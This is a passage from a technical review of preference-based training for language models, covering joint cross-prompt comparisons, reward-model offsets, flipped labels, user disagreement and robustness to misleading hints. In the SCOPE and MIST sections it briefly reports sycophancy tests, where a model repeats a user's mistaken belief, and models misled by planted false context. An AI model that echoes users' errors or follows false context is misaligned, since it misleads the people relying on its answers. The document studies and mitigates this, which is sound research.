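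Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a very similar model on same-prompt pairs from HelpSteer2, with a target of 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rejected one. Differences between prompts accounted for 13% of the variance in its scores, the lowest share of any of their 1.7-billion-parameter models, as expected from this reasoning. It ranked 75.3% of held-out pairs correctly, slightly more than models trained on ratings (74.5%) or with Bradley-Terry (74.8%). At 0.6 billion parameters, however, training on 0/1 targets instead of full ratings lowered accuracy from 68.6% to 65.0%. These results give no clear reason to prefer classifiers.

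*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found that models trained on HelpSteer2's ratings clearly outperformed Bradley-Terry models trained on choices between the same answers. A rating records how good an answer is as well as whether it was preferred, so the advantage may come from the richer labels.

### The gold reward model as a judge

A gold reward model gives a score to each answer, even if one is about cooking and the other about tax law, and the simulated annotator's choice depends only on the gap between the scores. A person might make more mistakes on a joint comparison than on a same-prompt one with the same gap. In the normal case, where joint labels were 72.5% accurate, a 29% drop in skill would bring accuracy back to 67.5%. Bansal and colleagues found lower agreement on joint comparisons of summaries, which suggests that such a drop is possible.

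The gold models' offsets may also be partly arbitrary. Sun and colleagues took these models from earlier papers and do not say what kind of labels they were trained on. If the labels were same-prompt comparisons, as in Anthropic's original data, the training loss did not determine the offsets.

Other reward models' scores differ between prompts far more than people's ratings do. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored HelpSteer2 answers with three models trained on pairwise preferences, and differences between prompts accounted for 45% to 64% of the variance in scores. If same-prompt labels were 67.5% accurate, joint labels from a gold model like these would be about 72% to 75% accurate. Joint labels from people who judged like HelpSteer2's raters would be no more accurate than same-prompt labels, because those raters' ratings showed almost no difference between prompts.

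Some of those differences had little to do with quality. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn prompts by length, every released model scored answers to the longer prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. People's ratings hardly differed between the two halves. Such a model would slightly favour answers to short prompts when labelling joint comparisons.

Arbitrary offsets cannot have inflated the final results directly, because those results measure how much better each chosen answer was than the average answer to the same prompt. The offsets should have made the joint labels less useful, but joint comparisons still did better.

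One possible reason is that the gold model computes its offsets from the text. A smaller network that reads the same text can learn to predict them and then use the labels to learn about quality. The experiment therefore shows that joint comparisons can help one network imitate another. If people's standards shift between prompts in ways the text doesn't predict, their joint judgements would be harder for a reward model to learn from.

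WildReward-8B was trained on signs of user satisfaction in conversations, with the aim of making its scores comparable across prompts, but it did not stand out from ordinary reward models either. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used it to select HelpSteer answers, its choices had an average rating of 3.24, within the range for the six ordinary reward models. This is only indirect evidence, because WildReward-8B was not trained on joint comparisons.

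### Choosing which pairs to label

*Reviving The Classics* examines which comparisons a developer with a limited budget should label. The researchers compared eight rules for choosing pairs, using three base models and the two Anthropic datasets. In each round, they drew 500 prompts, formed 20,000 candidate pairs from the answers, labelled between 125 and 1,000 of those pairs with a gold model, and retrained the reward model.

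The best rules used D-optimality, which picks the batch with the largest determinant of the Fisher information matrix. If all the pairs in a batch differ in the same feature, the determinant is zero, because they reveal nothing about the others. The rule therefore favours varied pairs with uncertain outcomes. Two other rules each consider only one side of this:

- Entropy sampling picks the pairs whose outcome the current model finds most uncertain.
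- Maximum difference picks the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward.

The two D-optimal rules, one of which also takes into account the pairs already labelled, made better use of the same number of labels than the other rules and gave more stable results.

The researchers repeated the experiment with joint comparisons, again choosing from 20,000 candidates. Joint comparisons made learning more efficient in most cases, whichever rule was used to choose the pairs. One measure was how well the reward model ranked 500 answers to the same prompt, which is what Best-of-N requires. So with a gold model as the judge, the benefit of joint comparisons carries over to ranking within a prompt.

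Entropy sampling gained the most from joint comparisons. The Fisher information suggests that this is because pairs from different prompts can be more informative. Two answers to the same prompt with nearly equal rewards are often almost the same text, so the model learns very little from comparing them, whereas answers to different prompts can have equal rewards and still differ in many features. More accurate labels are an unlikely explanation, because entropy sampling picks the pairs whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to 50%. If the model's predictions are reasonable, the labels for those pairs are among the least accurate.

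D-optimality doesn't quite suit Best-of-N, because it also rewards learning about features of the prompt alone. Same-prompt comparisons give no information about those features, so D-optimality can favor joint comparisons even where they would not improve any ranking within a prompt. A rule designed for Best-of-N would select comparisons that reduce uncertainty about differences between answers to the same prompt.

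### Prompts whose answers are too alike

A developer can also address the lack of diversity by keeping same-prompt comparisons but choosing better prompts. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find prompts whose answers differ enough to be worth comparing. They sample several answers to a prompt and use a reward model to predict the probability $p$ that each answer beats each of the others. The preference variance is the average of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$ over all the pairs. It is zero when $p=\tfrac12$ for every pair, and at most 0.25. A prompt offset does not change it.

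Their example of a low-variance prompt is "Are you an AI assistant?", where most answers are much the same. A request for help with hacking a computer has high variance, because some answers are refusals and others give the help.

DPO learns little from low-variance prompts because their labels mostly cancel out. At the start of training, the model matches the reference model, so every label pushes it towards the winner with the same weight. If the first answer wins with probability $p$, the average push towards it is proportional to $2p-1$. The value of $2p-1$ is 0.05 when the two answers' rewards differ by 0.1, and 0.76 when they differ by 2. The average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all pairs is four times the preference variance, so a prompt with very low variance can produce only a small average change.

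Guo and colleagues prove a related limit on DPO's gradient, but the first version of their theorem uses the preferences implied by the model being trained. When DPO starts, that model is identical to the reference model, so it gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, and the preference variance is zero on every prompt. The theorem would then imply that DPO cannot take a first step, which is wrong when the labels reflect real preferences. The second version uses the external reward model and adds terms for the mismatch between it and the model being trained. The simpler argument above supports their method without either version.

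In the experiments, DPO worked better with high-variance prompts than with randomly chosen or low-variance ones. Choosing prompts by variance also worked better than choosing them by the gap in reward, even when the reward model had only 1 or 3 billion parameters. With UltraFeedback's original labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on the whole dataset.

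This approach avoids comparing answers to different prompts, but it requires several answers to each candidate prompt and a reward model already good enough to score them. It also leaves out prompts on which all the answers are equally bad, which joint comparisons can still use. To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers could have human judges label 10,000 joint comparisons of randomly chosen answers and 10,000 same-prompt comparisons on high-variance prompts, then test how well the reward model trained on each set ranks new answers within each prompt.

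## How the methods hold up across prompts, users and settings

Studies of joint and cross-prompt data cover a narrow range of conditions. The table shows what three of the main ones varied.

| | Bansal and colleagues (JPO) | Sun and colleagues (reward models) | Yin and colleagues (RPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-prompt labels | Joint judgements | Simulated joint judgements | Derived from existing labels |
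| Training prompts | Reddit posts, dialogue | Dialogue, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback | Dialogue, Reddit posts |
| Test on a new kind of prompt | None with joint judgements | None | Dialogue model on AlpacaEval2 |
| Base models | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2B and 7B, Llama 3 8B | LLaMA2-7B and 13B, Mistral-7B |
| Share of wrong labels | Not varied | Six levels | Not varied |
| Source of training labels | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gold reward models | People |
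| Annotator population | Not varied | No people involved | Not varied |
| Language | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied |

The last two rows are empty for all three studies. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators do not represent the world's population and call for research on how different groups judge. Most of the evidence below on faulty labels and disagreeing users comes from same-prompt comparisons, so it shows what can go wrong in preference training but doesn't show whether joint comparisons are more or less vulnerable.

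### New prompts and new kinds of prompt

Nearly all the published results for joint comparisons concern unseen prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, as when a model trained on Reddit posts summarises other Reddit posts. Asking that model to write code or answer medical questions would test it on a different kind of prompt.

With perfect training, the mix of prompts would not affect the answers of a model trained with DPO or JPO, because the best model $\pi^*$ has a separate solution for each prompt. With a DPO-style loss that uses joint comparisons but leaves out the prompt term, the answers a model learns for one prompt depend on which other prompts are in the dataset. In the two-prompt example, that loss gave B's better answer a probability of 0.975 because the judges compared B's answers with A's, which were much better. If they had compared B's answers with answers to a prompt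 on which the reference model did equally well, the partition terms would have been equal and the probability would have been the correct 0.731.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, published in August 2026, tests a change of kind, though only with same-prompt data. The researchers used DPO to train two small models to withstand misleading hints in questions with a known answer. One version used only prompts with misleading hints. The other, called SCOPE, also used prompts with correct hints, irrelevant text or no hint. They then tested the models, without further training, on three outside benchmarks:

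- GSM-IC adds irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems.
- GSM-Plus changes the wording or details of arithmetic problems.
- A set of sycophancy questions tests whether a model repeats a user's mistaken belief.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Training | GSM-IC | GSM-Plus | Sycophancy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 98.3 | 84.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | DPO, misleading hints only | 99.0 | 85.3 | 57.3 |
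| Qwen3-4B | SCOPE | 99.7 | 87.3 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 80.7 | 64.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO, misleading hints only | 90.0 | 63.3 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SCOPE | 90.7 | 66.0 | 53.3 |

SCOPE scored highest in every column, but with 300 questions per benchmark, a score between 50% and 85% has a standard error of 2 to 3 points. Only Llama's 10-point gain over the untrained model on GSM-IC clearly exceeds the noise, and DPO on misleading hints alone achieved nearly all of it. A third method, which trained Llama on its own generated answers, lowered its score by about 9 points on both arithmetic benchmarks, which were outside the training domain.

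Distributionally robust versions of DPO try to prepare for a shift during training. Instead of minimising the average loss on the training data, they minimise the worst average loss over all the datasets that are close to it. If $P$ is the distribution of training comparisons and $\ell_\theta$ is the DPO loss on one comparison, a version that measures closeness by the KL divergence solves

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell_\theta\big],$$

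where $\rho$ sets how large a shift to prepare for. The worst distribution $Q$ gives each comparison a weight proportional to $\exp(\ell_\theta/\tau)$, where $\tau$ gets smaller as $\rho$ grows. A comparison that the model ranks wrongly by 2 has a loss of 2.13, and one that it ranks correctly by 2 has a loss of 0.13. With $\tau = 1$, the first gets 7.4 times the weight of the second.

Giving more weight to comparisons that the model finds hard helps if the new setting has more of them. But the method can only reweight comparisons that are already in the data, so it can't prepare a model for code if the dataset contains no code. It also gives extra weight to mislabeled comparisons, because a good model will disagree with their labels.

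### Wrong labels

Suppose people prefer one answer to another 73.1% of the time. If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, that answer will be preferred in 63.9% of the labels, and if 40% are flipped, in 54.6%. It still comes out ahead, but with 40% flipped, it takes about 30 times as many judgements to establish this as it would without errors. Flips that depend on the text are worse. If annotators tire of long answers and routinely pick the wrong one when both are long, collecting more labels will make the wrong preference look more certain.

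In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this second kind of error with same-prompt comparisons. They used a randomly initialised formula to compute a flipping probability for each pair from features such as the answers' lengths, then flipped the labels of the pairs with the highest probabilities. They adjusted the formula to flip between 10% and 40% of the training labels and left the test labels unchanged.

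They compared DPO with several methods designed for noisy labels, including their own, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO). FA-DPO estimates a probability $\varepsilon$ that each label has been flipped. If the model gives the labelled choice a probability of $p$, the observed label should have the probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p),$$

and FA-DPO trains on the negative logarithm of this. DPO changes the model in proportion to $1-p$. In FA-DPO the factor becomes

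$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon}\,(1-p).$$

If the model assigns a label a probability of only $p = 0.12$, DPO gives that label a factor of 0.88, which FA-DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ reduces to 0.23. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the label has no effect, and above 0.5 the factor turns negative, so the model learns the opposite preference. Distributionally robust training would instead increase the label's weight. To choose between the two approaches, a developer has to decide whether the comparisons a model gets wrong are more likely to be hard or mislabelled.

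The table shows results for the 1-billion-parameter model Pythia-1B. Each cell gives two percentages, accuracy and win rate. Accuracy is the share of correctly labelled test pairs that the trained model ranks correctly. The win rate is measured against the supervised fine-tuned model, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. HH Golden is a version of Anthropic's dialogue data with a large gap in quality between preferred and rejected answers.

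| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | HH Golden, DPO | HH Golden, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 / 67.0 | 73.1 / 66.9 | 98.9 / 87.0 | 99.6 / 88.7 |
| 10% | 61.8 / 60.1 | 67.2 / 68.5 | 93.5 / 34.1 | 99.2 / 88.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 / 56.4 | 69.8 / 66.9 | 83.5 / 30.0 | 98.1 / 82.9 |
| 30% | 55.4 / 64.7 | 71.0 / 69.8 | 73.3 / 21.1 | 99.0 / 87.7 |
| 40% | 51.9 / 64.4 | 70.8 / 69.8 | 58.6 / 26.9 | 98.8 / 78.6 |

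As more labels are flipped, DPO's accuracy falls steadily on both datasets, but its win rate does not. On HH Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 5 points and win rate by 53. On UltraFeedback, DPO with 40% flipped labels ranked test pairs barely better than chance, yet still beat the fine-tuned model 64% of the time. Xu and colleagues say DPO's win rate drops rapidly with more flips, which fits HH Golden but not UltraFeedback. Flips tied to length may also have changed how long the model's answers were, and the judge's choices may have depended partly on length. Whatever the cause, neither measure is a safe substitute for the other when labels are noisy.

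Flipped labels also hurt larger models. On UltraFeedback, raising the share of flipped labels from 20% to 40% cut DPO's accuracy from 73.9% to 65.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71.4% to 62.1% for Mistral-7B. Mistral's win rate was already below 50% at 20%, so DPO had made it worse than the model it started from. FA-DPO kept the accuracy of both models above 78%.

FA-DPO's advantage in these tests probably overstates how much it would help with real annotation errors. The simulated flips came from the same type of formula that FA-DPO uses to detect them, although the researchers made detection harder by letting FA-DPO use only the answers' lengths. FA-DPO was also more accurate on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, which may be because more errors of one regular kind make the pattern easier to find and undo. Without added flips, FA-DPO ranked UltraFeedback pairs 5 points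 more accurately than DPO but had the same win rate.

None of these numbers applies to joint comparisons. Sun and colleagues varied the errors in simulated joint labels, but their annotator mostly made mistakes on pairs with similar rewards, whereas Xu and colleagues flipped labels based on how the text looked. A judge who favours long answers could distort the labels more in joint comparisons, where a one-line fact may be compared with a 500-word essay. Repeating Sun and colleagues' experiment with label flips that depend on length would show whether joint comparisons keep their advantage.

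### Languages with one answer per prompt

Bansal and colleagues suggest using joint comparisons for languages such as Kalamang but don't test them on such languages. Their datasets are in English, as are those of the other two studies in the table.

The closest evidence for languages with little training text is the JPO model trained only on joint comparisons, which beat DPO on summaries but not on dialogue. That experiment reproduces the shortage of answers but not the shortage of text, because Mistral-7B had already been trained on a great deal of English. GPT-3.5 Turbo could also judge English well enough to label the data. Generalising from one prompt to another is likely to be harder in a language that the model has seen little of in training.

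A proper test would give each method the same number of hours from native speakers, since their time is the scarce resource. One group could judge joint comparisons of existing answers, another could write second answers and make same-prompt comparisons, and a third could label single answers for KTO. Reading two prompts and two answers takes longer than labelling one answer, so joint comparisons would have to improve the model more per judgement to be worth using.

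### Users who disagree

Labels can conflict because people want different things, as well as because labellers make mistakes. If half of all users prefer short answers, half prefer long ones, and everyone always chooses what they prefer, the pooled data shows a 50% preference for each, the same as if nobody cared about length. The reward difference is then zero, and training leaves the reference model's behaviour unchanged.

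With three answers, pooling can produce a ranking that nobody holds. Suppose an explanation comes in short, medium and long versions:

- 60% of users rank them short, medium, long.
- 40% of users rank them medium, long, short.

Most users prefer short to medium, but a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to all three comparisons ranks medium first, short second and long third, with rewards of about 0.31, 0 and −1.24. It predicts that 58% of users prefer medium to short, when only 40% do.

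Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why. For a single prompt, with unlimited data and a reward model free to give each answer any score, the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda score, named after an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda score is its average chance of beating an answer drawn at random from those in the comparisons. The proof takes one step. At the minimum of the loss, changing the reward of answer $y$ slightly has no effect, which requires

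$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big],$$

where $z$ is the randomly drawn answer. The left side is the Borda score, and the right side rises with $r(y)$, so the two put the answers in the same order.

In the example, the short answer beats one of the other two, chosen at random, 60% of the time, the medium answer 70% and the long answer 20%. Medium wins because everyone prefers it to long. Halpern and colleagues note that this rule favours compromises that few people object to, and that its critics say it rewards blandness.

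Seemingly technical choices can also change the winner. Many developers replace the annotators' split votes with the majority's choice before training. In the example, short would then beat both alternatives and come first. Short would also win if the data contained four paraphrases of the medium answer instead of one. Each paraphrase would have five alternatives, three of them near-copies that it beats only half the time. Each paraphrase's Borda score would fall to 58%, and short would overtake them with 60% because of which answers the language model generated, not because any user's preferences had changed.

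Preference training can then exaggerate a small difference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap of 0.31 between medium and short multiplies the odds of the medium answer by about 21. The trained model would therefore strongly favour the medium answer, even though 60% of users prefer the short one.

### Joint comparisons made by different users

Halpern and colleagues' theorem is about answers to one prompt, but its proof doesn't rely on the prompt being the same. The proof therefore also works for prompt-and-answer pairs drawn at random from a larger collection. The following consequences are not from their survey.

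Joint comparisons can show how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer the short answer to the medium one, and the other 40% find the short one useless. Same-prompt comparisons of the two would favour the short answer by 60% to 40%. Now suppose users compare each answer with a range of answers to other prompts. The first group might choose the short answer 70% of the time and the medium one 65%, while the second group might choose the short answer 10% of the time and the medium one 60%. Across all users, the short answer wins 46% of its comparisons and the medium one wins 63%, so the pooled reward ranks the medium answer higher. Many people would consider this the better outcome, but it means that changing the comparison format could change the ranking even if every user's tastes stayed the same.

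Joint comparisons also introduce a problem that same-prompt comparisons don't have. Let $r_u(x,y)$ be the reward that user $u$ gives to an answer, and suppose users differ only in how much they care about each prompt's topic:

$$r_u(x,y) = r(x,y) + c_u(x).$$

When a user compares two answers to the same prompt, the term $c_u(x)$ cancels. In a joint comparison, the difference $c_u(x_1)-c_u(x_2)$ remains. A user's tendency to judge generously would still cancel, because the same person judges both answers, but their interest in one topic over another would not.

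The offset a reward model learns between two prompts can depend on who judges them. For example, a recipe and an explanation of a tax rule might be equally good, but half of the users like cooking and rate the recipe 1 higher, while the other half rate the tax answer 1 higher. If a random sample of users judges the pair, each answer wins half the time. But if 80% of the judges like cooking, perhaps because the annotation platform lets people choose their topics, the recipe wins 63.9% of the time and the reward model learns an offset of 0.57 in its favour. The offset would be −0.57 if 80% preferred tax. This problem could not arise with JPO, because a single AI model made all the training judgements, but it would arise in a joint dataset labelled by people.

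If an error adds the same amount to every recipe's score, the effect depends on how the developer uses the reward. Best-of-N would still pick the same responses, but filtering training data by score would keep too many recipes. A reward model that shares its parameters across prompts could also start to favour features common in recipes, such as numbered steps.

Disagreement between users also complicates the search for cycles, which would be evidence that no single reward explains the judgements. Suppose one third of users rank three prompt-and-answer pairs $p, q, s$, another third rank them $q, s, p$, and the rest rank them $s, p, q$. Two thirds of users then prefer $p$ to $q$, two thirds prefer $q$ to $s$, and two thirds prefer $s$ to $p$. These majority preferences form a cycle, although every user has a consistent ranking. To show that the comparison itself changes people's preferences,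 researchers would have to ask each person to judge all three comparisons several times and find cycles within individual people's choices.

Randomly assigning judges to comparisons would prevent an accidental link between topics and users. Recording which annotator made each judgement, and giving each annotator many different prompts, would let a model estimate $c_u(x)$ for broad topics. Both precautions are easy to take before data collection, but their absence is difficult to correct for afterwards.

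### Stating the user, the criterion or the context

A developer can avoid averaging over users by telling the model who the reader is or what standard applies. The model then learns a reward $r(x,z,y)$, where $z$ is this extra information, such as "the reader is a beginner" or "judge only factual accuracy". In the length example, it can learn that one group wants short answers and the other long ones.

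The mathematics of DPO stays the same when a context $z$, such as a user description, is added to the prompt $x$, because the two together act as the prompt. The partition term becomes $Z(x,z)$, which cancels if both answers have the same prompt and context. If the contexts differ, the difference $\beta[\log Z(x,z_1)-\log Z(x,z_2)]$ remains. A same-prompt comparison with an added user description is therefore still a same-prompt comparison, but comparing how well an answer serves two different users is a joint one.

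*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis et al., 2024) divides the judgement into two steps, choosing the context that applies and then comparing answers within it. The data include pairs of answers for which the preference reverses when the stated context changes. Pitis and colleagues found that existing preference models benefited from the added context but did not fully account for it. The paper compares answers to the same prompt, so it does not test joint data.

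The developer often doesn't know what makes users' preferences differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who restated the Borda result for preference training, call these unrecorded influences hidden context. They propose predicting a range of rewards for each answer instead of one number. The developer can then tell from a wide range that people disagree, but couldn't tell this from the reward of zero in the 50–50 example.

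Group-robust preference optimisation applies the worst-case idea to users. It requires a label for the group that made each training judgement, and it gives more weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst. Suppose 60% of users always choose the short answer and 40% always choose the long one. Ordinary training produces a model with a 60% preference for the short answer, with a loss of 0.51 for the majority and 0.92 for the minority. Minimising the larger of the two losses makes the model indifferent between the answers, with a loss of 0.69 for each group. This is fairer, but the model still fits neither group. Conditioning on the group could bring both losses close to zero, provided the model is also given the user's group when it answers.

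The best experiment on comparisons across contexts comes from robotics. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) assumes that people's underlying preferences are stable, but that the importance of particular features depends on the situation. For example, a person who wants a robot to be careful around electronics minds a full coffee mug near a laptop much more than an empty mug.

People judge which of two situations better respects one named feature, such as distance from the laptop. The situations may differ in context, so this is a joint comparison with a stated criterion. People can also answer that the two are equal, for instance when the stove is off in both and the robot's distance from it makes no difference. A Bradley-Terry model turns the answers into an adjusted value for the feature. The robot then uses ordinary comparisons between situations to learn how a particular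 person weighs the adjusted features.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tested this with simulated users and a simulated robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil. The baselines learned shared features from general preferences on up to 50 training tasks. The new method needed a tenth as many preference comparisons to reach the same accuracy, and was up to 15% more accurate with only 5 to 10 comparisons. In a separate study, 12 people successfully taught the system their own context-dependent preferences.

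These results do not show that joint comparisons would work equally well for text. Each of the robot's tasks had three known features, and 23 numbers described the whole situation. In one of the two simulated experiments, the researchers also assumed that users knew which feature depended on the context. But the study suggests a way to make joint comparisons of text easier. A developer could ask which answer better follows its own prompt's length limit, or which contains more unsupported claims, instead of which is better overall, and learn separately how much each user cares about these things.

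### Context that may mislead

A model that adapts to what its prompt says about the user or situation must also handle prompts that contain false information. SCOPE addresses this by changing which pairs the model trains on, and leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* introduces a benchmark called MIST. It has 1,000 questions, each in four versions: with no added context, with context that points to a wrong answer, with context that points to the correct answer, and with irrelevant context. The misleading context might be a forum reply, a search result or a supposed answer key. The main measure is the share of a model's correct answers without context that become wrong when the context is misleading. Even large commercial models were misled, with rates of 10.5% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.8.

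For the training pairs, the researchers ran the model on a separate set of questions and kept those it answered correctly without a hint but incorrectly with a misleading one. The incorrect answer became the rejected one, and the preferred answer was a correct one from the same model, usually the one it gave without a hint. They used each pair four times, once with each version of the prompt, so each version made up a quarter of the training data. Both answers in a comparison had the same prompt, including its context, so the results concern only same-prompt data.

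The table compares SCOPE with the untrained models, with supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts and preferred answers, and with DPO on the misleading prompts alone. The first four numeric columns give the percentage of correct answers for each kind of context, and the last gives the percentage of correct answers lost to misleading context.

| Model | Training | None | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | Lost |
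|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | DPO, misleading only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Supervised fine-tuning | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
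| Llama-3.2-3B | DPO, misleading only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

DPO on misleading prompts alone made Llama tend to reject hints in general. Its accuracy with correct hints fell from 78.5% to 56.4%, below the 70.9% it achieved with no hint. A benchmark with only misleading hints would have shown a clear improvement and no sign of this drop. SCOPE avoided the problem with the same loss function, so the choice of training pairs caused it.

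The SCOPE paper concludes that the method roughly halves the share of lost answers on both model families, but the reduction for Llama is about a third. SCOPE's advantage over simpler remedies is smaller. Without any training, a warning in the prompt that outside information may be unreliable reduced the share to 18.3% for Qwen and 21.6% for Llama, within about 2 points of SCOPE. Compared with the warning, SCOPE mainly improved accuracy when the context was correct or absent. Each trained model comes from a single training run, so differences of 1 or 2 points could be luck.

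Replacing the matched pairs with unmatched or random ones raised Qwen's share of lost answers from 16.3% to 23.6%. Leaving out the pairs for any one of the three harmless kinds of context changed that share by less than 1 percentage point, though accuracy on those kinds of context fell slightly. Matching the pairs therefore seems to matter more for resisting misleading hints than including every kind of context. SCOPE was far from a complete solution. When the misleading hint claimed to be an answer key, Qwen still lost 30.4% of its correct answers after training, compared with 60.9% before.

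In all of SCOPE's training data, the correct answer stays the same whatever the context. That suits arithmetic and factual questions, but the data of Pitis and colleagues include cases where a change of context should reverse the preference. A model trained only on pairs like SCOPE's might learn to ignore a request for a short answer as well as a false answer key. A developer who wants a model to follow users' stated preferences and also check factual claims could mix the two kinds of data, then test each behaviour separately.
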